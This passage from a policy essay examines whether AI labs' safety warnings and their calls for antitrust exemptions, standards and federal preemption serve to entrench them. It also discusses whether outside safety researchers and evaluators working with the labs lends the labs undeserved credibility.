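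The message wasn't new for Anthropic either. In June, Amodei had complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving far faster than politics. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

Since nobody can see an executive's motives, it is more useful to look at what the companies asked for. Critics told reporters that the proposals would entrench the leading labs. *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026) describes similar worries about innovation and competition, as well as about China. Whether the critics are right about a slowdown depends on who has to slow down. If only the leading labs did, their competitors would have time to catch up, whereas the leaders would keep their lead if every developer had to slow down equally. Critics should therefore want to know whether a proposal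 covers companies well behind the frontier.

Technical standards could do more harm to competitors, because their details can exclude companies without naming them. If a standard required developers to monitor how customers use a model, open-weight developers would automatically fail it. In September, OpenAI called for standards that don't exist yet, so there are no clauses to examine. Requiring developers to have a licence would be the most direct way to keep newcomers out. Altman suggested this to the Senate in 2023 for AI above a certain level of capability, but neither company's federal proposals of June 2026 would require it.

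The charge that the labs are avoiding rules has the most force when it concerns their wish to coordinate. American antitrust law usually treats an agreement between competitors to produce less or delay a product as illegal, whatever their reasons. The labs have therefore called for an exemption that would let them cooperate on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call this request "a ruse" and set out another way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership.

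Antitrust law poses a real problem for safety cooperation, so "ruse" is a strong word. A Lawfare article recommends "safe harbours", rules that protect companies from antitrust cases if they stick to genuine safety work. Congress could copy the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Without a new law, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance committing them to weigh the benefits and harms of safety cooperation instead of condemning it automatically.

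However, a partial remedy already exists, because companies can describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask for its formal view of whether the plan is legal. An article in ProMarket, which covers competition policy, points to this option and raises the concern that a coalition of companies formed around the dangers of Anthropic's model Mythos could become a front for a cartel. A lab that had asked the department and received a useless answer would have a much better case for an exemption.

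The scope of the exemption matters more than whether there is one. In July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would let labs share information about threats. Telling a competitor how someone attacked a model reduces competition very little, but agreeing on when each lab will release its next model reduces it a great deal and could hurt customers. Hanley and Rao's charge would look much weaker if the labs accepted a narrow exemption with an official present, a public record and an expiry date. It would look stronger if the labs wanted a broad exemption and lost interest in a law once they had it.

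A week after OpenAI's call for standards, OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the White House accord, which has no penalties. The timing fits the charge that the warnings were a way of getting voluntary rules in place of binding ones. But both companies had already published proposals for federal laws in June, and Anthropic's fits that charge much less well than OpenAI's. Anthropic proposed an agency that could block a deployment, which goes well beyond anything in the accord, while OpenAI's plan would let a lab carry on after failing the federal test.

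The labs' calls for national rules could still prove the critics right if they lead to preemption, where federal law overrides state law. Both labs would accept preemption, though Anthropic only in exchange for a strong federal law. If Congress passes a weak law that ends the Illinois audits, a lab that campaigned for that law will have reduced regulation. No such law had passed by early December, so this is still a prediction.

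### Should safety researchers work with the labs?

Some safety advocates make a version of the second charge against their own side, arguing that each respected researcher who joins a lab, and each outside group that tests its models, makes the lab look safer than it is. An official who sees the name of the evaluator METR in a company's report may assume that an independent group has the problem under control. Birhane and colleagues list the general pattern as "ethics washing", one of their 27 mechanisms, in which a company poses as a guardian of safety without doing anything meaningful about it. AI Now makes a similar point about funders, arguing that philanthropists' and governments' interest in extreme risks ended up strengthening governments' ties with the industry.

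Advocates who do work with labs answer that they would otherwise know less. No US law gives outsiders the right to examine an unreleased model, so an evaluator who refuses to deal with the company doesn't get to see it, and the lab will probably release it anyway. Cooperation has also produced things that critics of the labs now rely on. METR's predecessor helped Anthropic write the first safety framework, and three states have since made such frameworks compulsory. The OpenAI employees who objected to their company's links with a super PAC could press OpenAI's head of global affairs in a meeting because they worked there.

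Both sides' claims are plausible, but neither side has much evidence of how large the effect is. To show that cooperation does harm, critics would need to find an official who held back from a binding rule because safety researchers were working with the labs. Newsom's veto message comes closest. Defenders would need to find a danger that only an insider could have discovered and that the lab addressed because the insider discovered it. Such cases may exist, but the lab would often have good reason not to disclose them.

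The terms of the work probably matter more than the decision to cooperate. An evaluator who can publish without the company's approval, and who could survive losing access, gives a lab less undeserved credibility than one who can do neither. Funding matters too. Ten of Wei and colleagues' experts worried about companies' influence over academics, and even an honest researcher might choose a subject that the lab finds comfortable if their next grant comes from that lab.

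Encode, the advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, has stayed independent of the labs. It has fought OpenAI in public, though its staff praised the company when OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audits. But Encode campaigns for laws, which it can do without access to the labs' models. Evaluators need that access, and as long as they depend on a lab's permission to get it, critics will have reason to question their independence. A legal right to test models, with funding that doesn't come from the labs, would remove most of the problem. The labs could support such a right if they want outsiders to believe the warnings they gave in September.
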